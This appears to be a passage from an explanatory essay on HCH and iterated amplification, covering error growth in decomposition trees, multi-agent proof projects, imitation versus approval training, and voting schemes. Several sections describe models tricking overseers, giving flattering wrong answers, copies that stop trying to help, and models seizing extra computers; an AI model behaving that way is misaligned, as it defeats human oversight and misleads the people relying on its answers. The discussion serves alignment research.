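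The rule that every step must pass can also reject more true claims in larger trees. If judges correctly pass a sound step 90% of the time, independently of each other, a true claim with four steps survives about 66% of the time, and one with 50 steps about 0.5%. Taking a majority vote of five judges on each step raises the 50-step figure to about 65%. Voting helps HCH less, however, because five copies of Hugh are likely to make the same mistake.

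### Summarising a book from its parts

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues had tried decomposition only on simple algorithmic tasks. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried it on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could read roughly 1,500 words at a time, to summarise books that averaged more than 100,000 words.

A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised them. The program then joined several summaries, and the model summarised those, and so on until one summary covered the book. To train the model, people wrote summaries or chose the better of two. They judged a summary only against the text it was made from, so nobody had to read the whole book. Without the splitting, each training example would have cost over 50 times as much.

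For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and over 15% scored five, but on average its summaries were much worse than the human ones and tended to read like lists of events. Ratings for whole books were also lower than for any separate step, because errors and omissions at each level carried into the next.

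Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about missing love or resentment that builds up through details too small to appear in any chapter summary.

HCH should do better than this on some books. In OpenAI's system, a fixed program split up the book, and there was no way to send questions from the higher levels back down to the passages. Hugh could read the summary, wonder about the sudden engagement and send a copy of himself to check the chapter. The slow build-up of resentment is harder to catch, because he has to suspect it before he can ask about it.

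### A proof by dozens of agents

Language models can now split problems into parts themselves, and their clearest success has been in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running Claude, the company's AI model, rewrote a simplified version of his proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In 11 days, they wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

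Their early attempts failed much as the relay had. The agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and other agents could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Agents could also find existing theorems by searching their descriptions, then reuse those theorems.

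This resembles Vaniver's sketch of how the tree might prove a conjecture. The pieces were small, averaging about 440 lines. But the agents knew far more mathematics than most people, and they shared their files, so they could avoid the repeated work that Vaniver expected in the tree.

The computer's checking made an even bigger difference. An agent could use a theorem without trusting whoever had proved it, and a false step couldn't pass up to the next level. The chance of error therefore doesn't grow with each step, as it does in a 50-step argument among film critics. Few questions outside mathematics and programming can be checked this way.

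The agents also had a plan to follow, since Wiles had already found the proof, and a researcher occasionally told them which parts to do first. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The result does show that a large team can carry out an enormous proof in pieces when somebody already knows how the main ideas fit together.

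*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports a second run with 1,000 agents and a newer model. The run took 28.7 hours, and the agents had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to steer them. One agent led and the other 999 helped, using an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. Their proof was a seventh as long as the first. A good enough model therefore didn't need the special platform, but this team was given even more of the plan in advance. Its instructions listed the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, and it received 47 proved results from the first run.

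Large teams have also worked on open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents solved one such problem in 88 hours, in a paper that mathematicians outside the company had yet to review. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about a century of work, far less than the three million years in the ten-level tree. But finishing many pieces doesn't mean that a team is close to an answer. In November 2026, 117 agents working on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, had 457 checked results after about twenty hours. The computer could confirm that each result was true, but not that anyone would need it. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, argues that none of this means an answer is any closer.

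### Wentworth's case against splitting problems

In a 2022 essay that he describes as a one-sided rant, Wentworth argues that ordinary workplaces already provide evidence against the hypothesis. He calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy", and thinks anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that people are bad at splitting up problems. Defenders of HCH say that its members, unlike bureaucrats, would all be trying to help. Wentworth answers that most bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help.

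He thinks the main difficulty is finding good ways to divide a problem. He accepts that this is sometimes possible, since production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But people struggle to find new divisions that work, and HCH would need them constantly. A single piece that nobody can split may make the whole attempt fail.

One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but neither knows which parts of their own knowledge the other is missing. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would write a much better contract. People have had good reasons for centuries to close this gap, but he doesn't think they have found a general way to do it.

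Wei Dai doubted that the comparison with companies applies. Economists usually attribute inefficiency in organisations to members' differing interests, which lead people to take credit for others' work, for example, or misstate their costs in a negotiation. Copies of Hugh have the same values, and their labour is free. Wentworth replied that the startups he had worked at, with about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, had plenty of coordination problems.

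Another commenter gave an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but they spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Eventually they let everyone do as they liked, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID. This saved a great deal of argument. The housemates had argued because it was hard to work out how much an activity mattered to someone else, not because anyone was cheating. Copies of Hugh working on different parts of a problem could have the same difficulty.

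Shah also argued that a company has to teach a complicated procedure to every new employee, while the designers of a tree can work it out once and give it to every copy. Wentworth agreed and said that people should be testing this. Shah added that a tree could be vastly larger than any company. Wentworth was unimpressed, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow and people could defend almost any failed idea by saying that it might work at an enormous scale.

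However, Wentworth thought a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he does alone. So he and Shah disagree mainly about where the improvement stops. Shah's view requires a medium-sized tree to do better than a small one, and a large tree to do better still, at least slightly, while Wentworth expects the gains to stop early.

### What happens with copies of one model

Copies of a language model are more like copies of Hugh than a company's employees are, because they start with the same knowledge and habits and have no careers to protect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several tests of how well such copies work together.

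In one test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. The agents either didn't mention what only they knew or didn't insist on it once the others seemed to agree.

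This supports Wentworth's view that shared aims are not enough. HCH has some protection because its copies don't vote and Hugh can ask each one for facts that count against the favourite, but he has to think of asking. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that better members can recover much of the loss.

The agents did much better when the parts of a task were independent. A team of 45 agents found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Agents working separately, with about a quarter of the computation and instructions to search only the core code, found 21. The two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw found in the core code. When Anthropic had teams build a computer game, whose parts all affect one another, every game was bad. Putting one agent in charge made little difference, though the models' poor taste in games was part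 of the problem.

Copies also tended to have the same ideas. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their part of the project the same name. Another team was free to build anything impressive, and more than half of its agents chose one of two kinds of program. They then ran into similar problems, although they could have warned each other. A tree made of one person's copies may waste much of its labour in the same way, unless different copies get instructions to try different things.

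### Insight and slow learning

An engineer who replied to Wentworth described another limit. Ten people can design a better device than one person, but in the engineer's experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their knowledge overlaps heavily. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change the software, and only someone who understands both will notice. In a tree, the copy studying the laser might report that the laser can't do the job, and the copy who could have changed the software would never hear about it.

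Some subjects also take more than one session to learn, which was the point of Yudkowsky's example about Hessian-free optimization. Notes can help, and a reader of the relay results suggested that every few players someone should only tidy them, but even well-organised notes can't replace a month of practice.

One reply is that understanding is built from small steps. Someone who thinks about a problem for a hundred years works on one small question after another, and can choose each question in light of the earlier answers, as Hugh can. That seems right, but that person also remembers many things they never write down, such as which approaches looked promising and what a typical example is like. In HCH, anything one copy learns and another needs has to fit in a message.

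The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem largely avoided this difficulty because their model had already learned a great deal of mathematics in training. We can therefore infer little from their success about what a tree of people could do if they had to learn the subject during their sessions.

The failures with people don't show how much the tree could solve either. A defender of Ought's work pointed out that Ought had looked for a method that could support a case for safety if it worked, and had picked hard tasks to test the method on. Nobody expected a few people with no special tools to solve the hardest exercises in an unfamiliar textbook. A much larger tree could store and reuse ways of splitting problems that had worked before, which small groups of volunteers had little chance to do.

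### How high the ceiling might be

Hubinger was applying a high standard when he said in 2021 that HCH was probably safe but not capable enough. His and Yudkowsky's example of a task worth building a powerful AI system for was designing advanced nanotechnology, and Hubinger suspected that a model imitating HCH couldn't do it.

He suggested using HCH to judge ideas that it hadn't come up with. A model would search for the hypothesis $h$ with the highest value of

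$$P_{\text{HCH}}(h) \times P(D \mid h),$$

where $P_{\text{HCH}}(h)$ is how likely HCH considers the hypothesis before seeing the data $D$, and $P(D \mid h)$ is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose HCH considers one explanation of a disease ten times as likely as another, but the second makes the patients' records fifty times as probable. The model would choose the second, even if nobody in the tree would have thought of it. This could make the system much more capable, but it does so by deliberately exceeding the tree.

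If Hugh is sensible, HCH should do at least as well as he does alone in one session, because he can always ignore his helpers. How much better it could do depends heavily on the task. Its maximum could be very high where somebody already knows how to divide the work and a computer can check the pieces. For example, if each of the 29,500 theorems took a copy of Hugh one day, the ten-level tree would have about 38,000 times as many people as it needed, but Hugh would have to know the relevant mathematics already. When the task was to judge what a long text implies, important information was lost in the experiments after only one or two levels, and it isn't known how much of that loss better questions could prevent.

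Some questions are beyond the tree however well people split them. If the people in the tree can only read and think, they can estimate the boiling point of a new chemical but can't measure it. A model that has learned the measured value has information the tree lacks. If a model produces a new mathematical proof, it's harder to tell whether it has exceeded the tree. The tree could in principle have found the proof by thinking, but nobody knows whether three million years of work in one-day sessions would have been enough.

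## Training a model to imitate the tree

The full tree is too large to supply training examples, so Christiano proposes training in rounds. In each round, people answer questions with help from the current model, and the next model learns to give the same answers without help. The current model stands in for everyone lower in the tree, so nobody has to assemble more than one level.

### The training loop

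Amplification, written Amp(M), is a person answering a question while able to consult the current model M. Imitation training teaches M to give the answers that Amp(M) gives. One round goes as follows:

1. The trainers draw a question from a large collection. A person splits it into smaller questions, puts them to M, reads the replies and writes an answer.
2. The trainers repeat this for many questions and keep each question with its final answer.
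3. They train a new model to produce those answers when it sees only the questions.
4. The new model replaces M, and the next round begins.

If $M_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds, the loss for the next one is

$$L(M_{n+1}) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[-\ln p_{n+1}(A_n \mid Q)\right], \qquad A_n = \text{Amp}(M_n)(Q).$$

Here $p_{n+1}(A_n \mid Q)$ is the probability that the new model assigns to the helped person's answer, and $\mathbb{E}_Q$ is the average over the collection of questions. This is ordinary imitation, except that the person being imitated has an assistant that improves every round.

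Suppose that each round works perfectly and the person is Hugh. Then the first three rounds give

$$M_1(Q) = H(Q, M_0), \quad M_2(Q) = H(Q, M_1), \quad M_3(Q) = H(Q, M_2).$$

The untrained model $M_0$ gives useless replies, so Hugh ignores them, and $M_1$ learns to answer as Hugh does alone. In the eye surgery example, $M_1$ could learn to report which factors come up in a clinical trial. In the second round Hugh can ask $M_1$ about the trial, so $M_2$ learns to list the factors a patient should consider. In the third round Hugh can ask $M_2$ for that list, so $M_3$ learns to advise the patient. $M_3$ gives the answer that a three-level tree would give, although nobody built such a tree.

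After $n$ rounds the model matches a tree of $n$ levels. If every question leads only to smaller ones, the answer to a question stops changing once the tree has enough levels to reach the smallest questions. M then gives the same answers as Amp(M), so M is a fixed point of Amp, and this fixed point is HCH.

Questions that depend on each other's answers may never settle. Suppose that, for the two witnesses who vouch for each other, $M_0$ rates Ann reliable and Bob unreliable. When Hugh is asked about Ann, he learns that Bob is unreliable and disbelieves Bob's praise of her. When he is asked about Bob, he learns that Ann is reliable and believes her praise of him. So $M_1$ rates Ann unreliable and Bob reliable, $M_2$ reverses both ratings, and they keep alternating forever. If $M_0$ had rated both witnesses reliable, every later model would have given the same ratings.

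Even for well-behaved questions, training can't reach the limit. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* notes that training arrives at HCH only if it produces a perfect predictor for every possible input, which would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. With finite amounts of each, training produces an approximation, and the argument about the limit doesn't show how good it is. Its quality also depends on the collection of questions. If the collection contains only patients' questions and none about clinical trials, the model gets no practice at the questions Hugh will need to ask it.

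Training M takes far less human labour than running the tree. Suppose each round needs 10,000 examples and each example takes a day. Ten rounds then take 100,000 person-days, about a ten-thousandth of what the ten-level tree needs for a single answer. Trainers can save more labour by letting M take the person's place some of the time, perhaps whenever it is confident. Hubinger expects the process to stop needing people fairly quickly, once M has learned to split questions properly.

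### Predicting a person and predicting the tree

Christiano's LessWrong post on HCH also describes versions that engineers could build. One of them, HCHᴾ, is the target of imitation training. It replaces the person at every level with a prediction algorithm, P. P predicts what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ, which is itself made of P's predictions.

HCHᴾ is different from asking P to predict HCH directly. Suppose P has learned from its training data that eye surgery has a rare complication. If P is predicting HCH directly, it can infer that such a large tree would surely find the complication, and mention it. In HCHᴾ, the predicted Hugh mentions it only if he asks a question that brings it out and the predicted copy below reports it. Christiano therefore expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general. Its advantage is that trainers can watch a person consult a model and correct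 P when it mispredicts what that person does, whereas they have no answers from HCH to check direct predictions against.

Christiano also defined max-HCHᴬ, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm A searches for the output that a person would rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ. In a third version, traders in a prediction market bet on what a person will say after consulting the market. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably be as capable as A, but that HCHᴾ probably could not match its predictor, nor the market its traders. This guess foreshadows the main argument about how to train the model, because max-HCHᴬ rewards high ratings and HCHᴾ imitates.

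### The 2018 experiments

OpenAI ran the first experiments with the loop, and its *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* described the idea as in its very early stages. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems that a computer could check, with a short program in place of the person. The program could split each problem but could not solve it efficiently alone.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
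|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffles | Where does an item end up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items, repeated up to 63 times? | Ask about half the shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Ask for the values of the variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Labelled groups | What label does the group containing this point have? | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
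| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance left | 24,000 |
| Pattern totals | What do the values of all strings matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the totals | 10,000 |

In the shuffling example, the program can look up where a single shuffle sends an item, so it can work out the result of two or three shuffles without the model. Once the model has learned those, the program can handle up to seven by asking the model about three shuffles, then three more, and looking up the last. Repeating this process raises the limit to 15, then 31, then 63.

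Finding the shortest path is more interesting because the program queries the model with the same question it has to answer. To find the first step from one point to another, it gets one suggestion from the model and an alternative by querying the model again or picking a neighbouring point at random. It then checks that both are really neighbours of the starting point and keeps whichever is closer to the destination. The model's suggestions are worthless at first, but each comparison can improve on them. The circularity did no harm here because the program could test the suggestions instead of just repeating them.

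The program stood in for a person, whose time is expensive, so the team avoided calling it for every training example. Instead, they trained another model, H′, to predict which subquestions the program would ask and how it would combine the replies. H′ and the main model together produced most of the training answers. Four processes ran in parallel: collecting the program's decisions, training H′ on them, generating answers with H′, and training the main model on those answers.

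For comparison, the team trained the same kind of model with ordinary supervised learning, which needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used no correct answers to the main questions, only the 6,000 to 24,000 calls in the table. It learned the tasks in slightly more training steps, with about twice as much computation per question.

These results are good evidence that the loop can be stable, since a model that began by answering at random might easily have kept learning from its own wrong answers. But Christiano and colleagues said the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split interesting problems, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they would do it. They expected realistic tasks to need many more examples.

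Later work, including the book-summarising experiment, took up parts of the programme. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, Möhn (2020) returned to the 2018 code to study what happens when the overseer, the person who answers with help and whose answers the model learns from, sometimes makes mistakes. A very small model became more reliable than its overseer. This can happen when the mistakes are random, because the right answer is still the most common one and a model that picks the most likely answer will usually find it. Möhn thought the experiments gave few insights beyond this, and left the field before testing larger models.

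The more recent *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyzes a chain in which each trusted model checks a stronger one. It measures strength on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about ten points out of eleven. When the final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the chain succeeded less than 52% of the time in every numerical example, even with the best number of steps. The loop also depends on passing something trustworthy up through a series of stronger models, though the paper studies supervising a model rather than imitating a tree.

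### Imitation or approval

Trainers could instead use approval training, in which the person in Amp(M) rates M's answers and M learns to earn high ratings. Ought and Christiano moved towards this approach, but Hubinger thinks they should have stayed with imitation.

His argument rests on a property he calls being "outer aligned at optimum". A loss function has it if every model that achieves the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what we want. In symbols, whenever

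$$L(M^*) = \min_M L(M),$$

the model $M^*$ must be trying to do what we want. No real model reaches the lowest loss, but Hubinger thinks the property still matters, because training pushes towards that point harder as methods improve. If the models at that point are harmful, better training makes matters worse.

One reader objected that no loss based only on a model's answers can pass this test, because for any perfect model, one can imagine another that gives the same answers but also breaks into the computer it runs on. Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model affects the world as part of its output.

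In imitation training, HCH, a tree containing only people, achieves the lowest loss. Approval training has a different tree, in which models and people alternate all the way down. At the top, the newest model gives whatever answer a person will approve of most. That person consults an older model, which was trained to win the approval of another person, who consulted a still older model, and so on. The top model's answer is not necessarily the one HCH would approve of most, because the people doing the approving have taken advice from models trained to win approval.

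Suppose Hugh would answer a question plainly and correctly, and would rate that answer eight out of ten, but would rate a flattering, wrong answer nine. A model that imitates Hugh perfectly gives the plain answer, because that is what he would have said, while a model trained perfectly on his approval gives the flattering one. In the next round, Hugh rates answers after reading the second model's flattering advice, which may make him easier to fool.

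To turn approval back into imitation, Hugh can write his own answer before reading the model's, then rate how close the two are. If he rates accurately, the limit is HCH again. Hubinger doubts that this would work, because Hugh still reads the model's answer, and a persuasive one could change his mind about what counts as close.

The main argument for approval is that people can often recognise a good idea they couldn't have come up with themselves. Wei Dai's example is designing a strong code, which involves trying to break each candidate. Under imitation, Hugh has to know how to split up codebreaking, so he must be an expert, and even then the tree is limited to known methods unless he can use it to invent new ones. Under approval, the model could find a new attack by chance, and Hugh would only have to see that it worked. The model may also learn more per example from ratings than from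 a measure of how close its imitation is. But codebreaking is a favourable case, because a successful attack is easy to verify. The overview warns that if bad ideas take years to fail, approval training could look better than imitation for a long time before anyone discovers the problem.

Saunders, writing as William_S (2019), argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that imitation and approval training arrive at the same answer given unlimited computation. A person in the tree could have copies go through every possible answer and return the one they rate highest, so a model that imitates this person would give the answer that approval training finds. Wei Dai objected that if people limited their search for safety, a good imitation would be limited in the same way. Saunders replied that he meant people who may do whatever they like. Instructions could rule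 out the dangerous search, but he thought it might be hard to do so while keeping the system capable, and nobody had worked out what a safe limited search looks like.

A standard method of approval training samples answers and makes the highly rated ones more likely. Wei Dai pointed out that if any answer can trick the overseer into rating it highly, long enough training will eventually sample that answer and reinforce it. Saunders agreed, and thought imitation had the same problem when the people being imitated search for answers. He hoped the overseer could spend more effort on each check as the number of samples grew, or reject anything doubtful even if that meant losing good answers, but he called these hopes unproven.

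Wei Dai still preferred to leave the search to people in the tree, because a person who knows what the question is about can decide how many options to try and which kinds to avoid, whereas the training process applies rules its designers chose beforehand to every question. Christiano answered that overseers need to withstand trickery anyway, because a competitive system must be able to search for high-scoring actions when it is in use, so keeping search out of training wouldn't remove the danger. He was counting mainly on small messages to make the overseers harder to trick.

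Saunders's later reply to Hubinger was closer to Hubinger's position than his first argument suggests. He thought imitation was probably safer for problems that people can solve by splitting them without any such search, and he would use it as much as possible. He was more worried that many problems can't be solved that way, possibly including the problem of finding better ways to split questions than people already use. He also noted that approval training can be limited too, for instance by accepting only answers from a library that people wrote in advance.

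So imitation has the clearer target, but how much safer it is depends on what people in the tree have to do to be useful. If hard questions force them to search for whatever they find most convincing, they again end up with advice selected for its appeal to them. Hubinger's fallback is to train by imitation first, then use the resulting model as a judge for reinforcement learning, since that judge would at least have learned from people whose advisers were not trying to please them.

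### When the best available copy is a bad one

Christiano had another reason for moving away from imitation. Each round makes Amp(M) more capable, but a model of a given size can only represent so much. Eventually the person with the model's help will do things that the model can't reproduce, and its closest imitation may be nothing like what anyone wanted.

Arbital's *Against mimicry* illustrates this with a robot that learns to stack blocks by copying a person. The person stacks the blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time, because that matches the person 5% of the time, while stacking slowly never does.

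The logarithmic loss gives the same result. Suppose the robot can't raise the probability of a fast success above some tiny number $\varepsilon$. Its average loss is then at least

$$-0.95 \ln \varepsilon - 0.05 \ln p_{\text{fail}},$$

and the only part left to improve is the second term, which is smallest when the robot always fails. Slow success earns nothing.

Something similar could happen with text. Suppose the person, with help, proves a theorem 95% of the time and otherwise gives up and guesses. A model too weak to write the proof can still guess much as the person does. The trainers would much prefer a longer, clumsier proof that the model could write, but the person never writes one, so the loss doesn't favour it.

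Christiano suggests having someone score how well the model's output achieves the demonstration's goal, and training the model to maximise that score. A tower built slowly would then score higher than one that collapsed. But this is a kind of approval training, and the rater can be fooled. Wei Dai proposed keeping imitation and having the overseer teach at the model's level, as an adult does with a child. The overseer would make its answers gradually harder, and when the model stopped learning, it would back off and try another approach. Christiano doesn't seem to have responded to this proposal. It would make the model somewhat less capable, since the overseer would be holding back its best answers, but the model would still be trained to imitate people. Larger models would only postpone the difficulty, because Amp(M) improves whenever M does.

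### How errors grow

Even a very good copy makes mistakes, and a tree gives them many chances to affect the final answer. In the shuffle experiment, the model was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on each level of question than the model was on the level below, because it needed several correct replies from the model at once.

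Suppose the final answer is right only if every node in the tree is right, and each node is right 99% of the time. If each person asks ten questions, a three-level tree has 111 nodes and gives the right answer about 33% of the time ($0.99^{111}$). A four-level tree has 1,111 nodes and almost never gives the right answer.

Engineers who build computers from unreliable parts have long had a remedy. They run three copies of a part and take the majority result. If each copy works with probability $R$, then, as Lyons shows, the majority is right with probability

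$$R^3 + 3R^2(1-R) = 3R^2 - 2R^3.$$

The first term is the probability that all three results are correct, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. For $R = 0.99$, the total is about 99.97%. The formula assumes that the copies fail independently and that the vote never goes wrong.

Copies of one model, like copies of Hugh, share some of their mistakes. The last column of the table is for the case where every copy makes the same mistake on one question in 200 and the remaining errors are independent. Each copy is still right 99% of the time.

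| Nodes | One answer per node | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 33% | 97% | 57% |
| 1,111 | about 0.001% | 72% | 0.4% |

If the copies' errors were independent, voting could make even the ten-level tree reliable. With 27 answers per node, combined by taking majorities of majorities, the chance of a mistake anywhere among its 1.1 billion nodes would be about one in 4,000. But extra votes can't reduce the error rate below one question in 200 when the copies share their errors. Voting also makes things worse on questions the model usually gets wrong, as a reader of Christiano's work pointed out. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

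These figures are pessimistic in one way, since a sensible person will sometimes notice a bad reply and ignore it. Christiano proposed a scheme to make use of this, in which three copies discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and each votes for every proposal it finds acceptable. The group then picks at random among the most popular proposals. He was mainly concerned with copies that have stopped trying to help, and hoped the others could recognise them.

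The copies need to discuss their answers because many questions have more than one good answer. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, three honest copies will probably propose three different answers, so counting identical answers won't help. Unless the copies can tell that another's proposal is good, the chance of a bad answer stays at 1%. The copies also need to be about equally able. Two honest copies are unlikely to outvote a much cleverer liar if the liar can persuade one of them.

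Voting takes time away from the question itself, so it makes the group less capable. Splitting a question adds ability but makes errors more likely. Christiano hoped the two could alternate and come out ahead on both counts. If a split adds $\Delta'$ to ability and multiplies the error rate by $R'$, while a vote costs $\Delta$ in ability and divides the error rate by $R$, they come out ahead when

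$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

For example, if each split makes errors ten times as common and each vote makes them a hundred times rarer, one vote offsets the errors added by two splits. The plan works if two splits add more ability than one vote removes. Christiano considered this plausible but far from certain, and said that cascading failures could be fatal if it didn't hold.

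Approval training tolerates occasional failures by the overseer better than imitation does. If an overseer rates answers from zero to one and gives a nonsensical rating 1% of the time, the average rating of any answer moves by at most 0.01, so a terrible answer still scores badly. A model that imitated the same overseer perfectly would produce nonsense 1% of the time, and the next round would build on that nonsense.

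### Yudkowsky on imperfect copies

Yudkowsky's overall objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* was that he could see no single, consistent set of choices that would make the whole scheme work. In a later exchange with Hubinger, he focused on the quality of the copies. He thinks other AI systems will destroy the world long before anyone can copy a person well enough for the copy to do the work of an army of that person. He expects earlier copies to be imperfect, and to kill everyone if they do enormous amounts of work.

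Part of this is an argument about timing. In one participant's restatement, anyone who can copy a trustworthy person almost perfectly has already built a very powerful AI. Copying a person looks harder than the easiest ways of building one, so somebody else will have taken an easier way years before. Yudkowsky said this was close to his view. He added that a large enough workload would eventually break even a perfect simulation of the person, but HCH would fail long before that.

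In the earlier debate, a commenter had offered some reassurance. If the model is a good but imperfect copy of Christiano, its small errors should lead to small departures from what he would do. If Christiano wouldn't disguise a harmful plan as a helpful one, a model that did so would be making a gross error.

Hubinger doesn't rely on this. He agrees with Yudkowsky that a model which merely behaves like a trusted person is unsafe to amplify, and perhaps unsafe to train at all. Such a model may be pursuing some other goal that happens to produce similar behaviour during training, and its errors could be large when circumstances change. Hubinger wants a model that actually aims to match the amplified person. He also wants that aim to concern only the model's outputs, so that it has no reason to seize more computers to imitate better. He believes fairly simple models of this kind exist, and would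 add oversight during training to help find one.

Yudkowsky asked whether Hubinger was picturing something like an old chess program, with a goal its designers wrote down, when modern training supplies only a loss. Hubinger answered that he was separating the problem of what kind of model to aim for from the problem of how to get it, and that so far he was describing only the first. Most of Yudkowsky's objection still stands, because a model that sincerely tries to copy Hugh can still lack the ability to do it well. Hubinger's proposal would make the model's errors honest ones, which is a real gain in safety, but they would still compound through a four-level tree, so the tree would fail just as often.

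## Why a faithful imitation should keep to concepts humans can understand

Besides making fewer errors, a perfect imitation of HCH would have the advantage that people should be able to understand its answers, because people produce every answer in the tree. If that is right, an answer that depends on an idea no human could grasp is a warning that the model has stopped imitating the tree.

### The argument

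1. A person takes every step in the tree.
2. A person can use only concepts that they already understand or can learn in the time they have.
3. HCH would therefore never give an answer that depends on a concept no node could grasp.
4. A faithful imitation gives only answers that HCH would give.
5. A model whose answer depends on such a concept has therefore left the reference process.

The claims that people take every step and that an imitation should match HCH's answers come from Christiano's definition. The limit on what people can use and the two conclusions are reconstructions. Christiano comes closest to stating that limit in *Towards formalizing universality*, where he asks whether there are "kinds of reasoning that work but which humans fundamentally can't understand". He raises this as a worry about how capable HCH can be, not as a reason to trust it.

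Training can enforce this conclusion through the imitation loss. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to an answer that nobody in the tree would write. At most 70% is left for the answers people do write, which adds at least 0.36 to the loss ($-\ln 0.7$). Training should therefore push the probability of such answers toward zero, at least for the kinds of question the trainers collected.

Much depends on what it means for a node to grasp a concept. Chess has examples of three cases that are worth keeping apart.

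| How far people understand it | Chess example | Can HCH's answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| One person already has the concept | A queen is worth more than a bishop | Yes |
| One person could learn it in a session | A new kind of sacrifice, learned from examples | Only if someone in the tree discovers it or reads about it |
| Nobody understands the result, but the tree can compute it | A winning move found by following every line to the end of the game | Only if the instructions allow it |

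### What a person can use

By definition, a person takes every step in the tree, but this restricts the tree less than it seems to, because people use tools. If Hugh has a chess program, he can copy its moves without understanding any of them, and a faithful imitation of Hugh would do the same. The argument therefore needs a rule against relying on machines whose workings nobody in the tree can follow. This rule is awkward for the training loop, because Hugh consults the current model in every round and can't follow its workings either.

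People also use concepts that they can't explain. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for solving problems in flashes of insight he couldn't explain. A tree of Ramanujans would give answers that few other people could follow, even though a person took every step. So the argument shows at most that somebody in the tree could use the concept, not that the reader of the answer will understand it.

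Small messages cause the opposite problem, as in Wei Dai's example of the translators. In the extreme case Christiano describes in *universality and security amplification*, the work is split so finely that the tree may have no knowledge of French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. Such a tree lacks concepts that every person in it has, and a faithful imitation would lack them too.

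### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The most direct experiment on how much people can learn from a machine's unfamiliar concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players don't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won a world championship title.

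The team represented a concept as a list of weights, $v$, on the activity inside AlphaZero's network. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares several ways the game could continue. The team searched for weights that gave the continuation it preferred a score at least as high as the ones it rejected, at every point along the way:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T.$$

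Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity when it is $t$ moves into the preferred continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity when it is $t$ moves into the rejected one. The team favoured lists in which most weights were zero, to keep each concept simple.

Most of the concepts they found this way were no use for teaching. Some applied to only one position, and others were already familiar to players. The team therefore trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new examples, which filtered out 97.6% of the concepts. They then tried to rebuild each remaining concept's list of weights, first from patterns in human games and then from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently did better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the originals.

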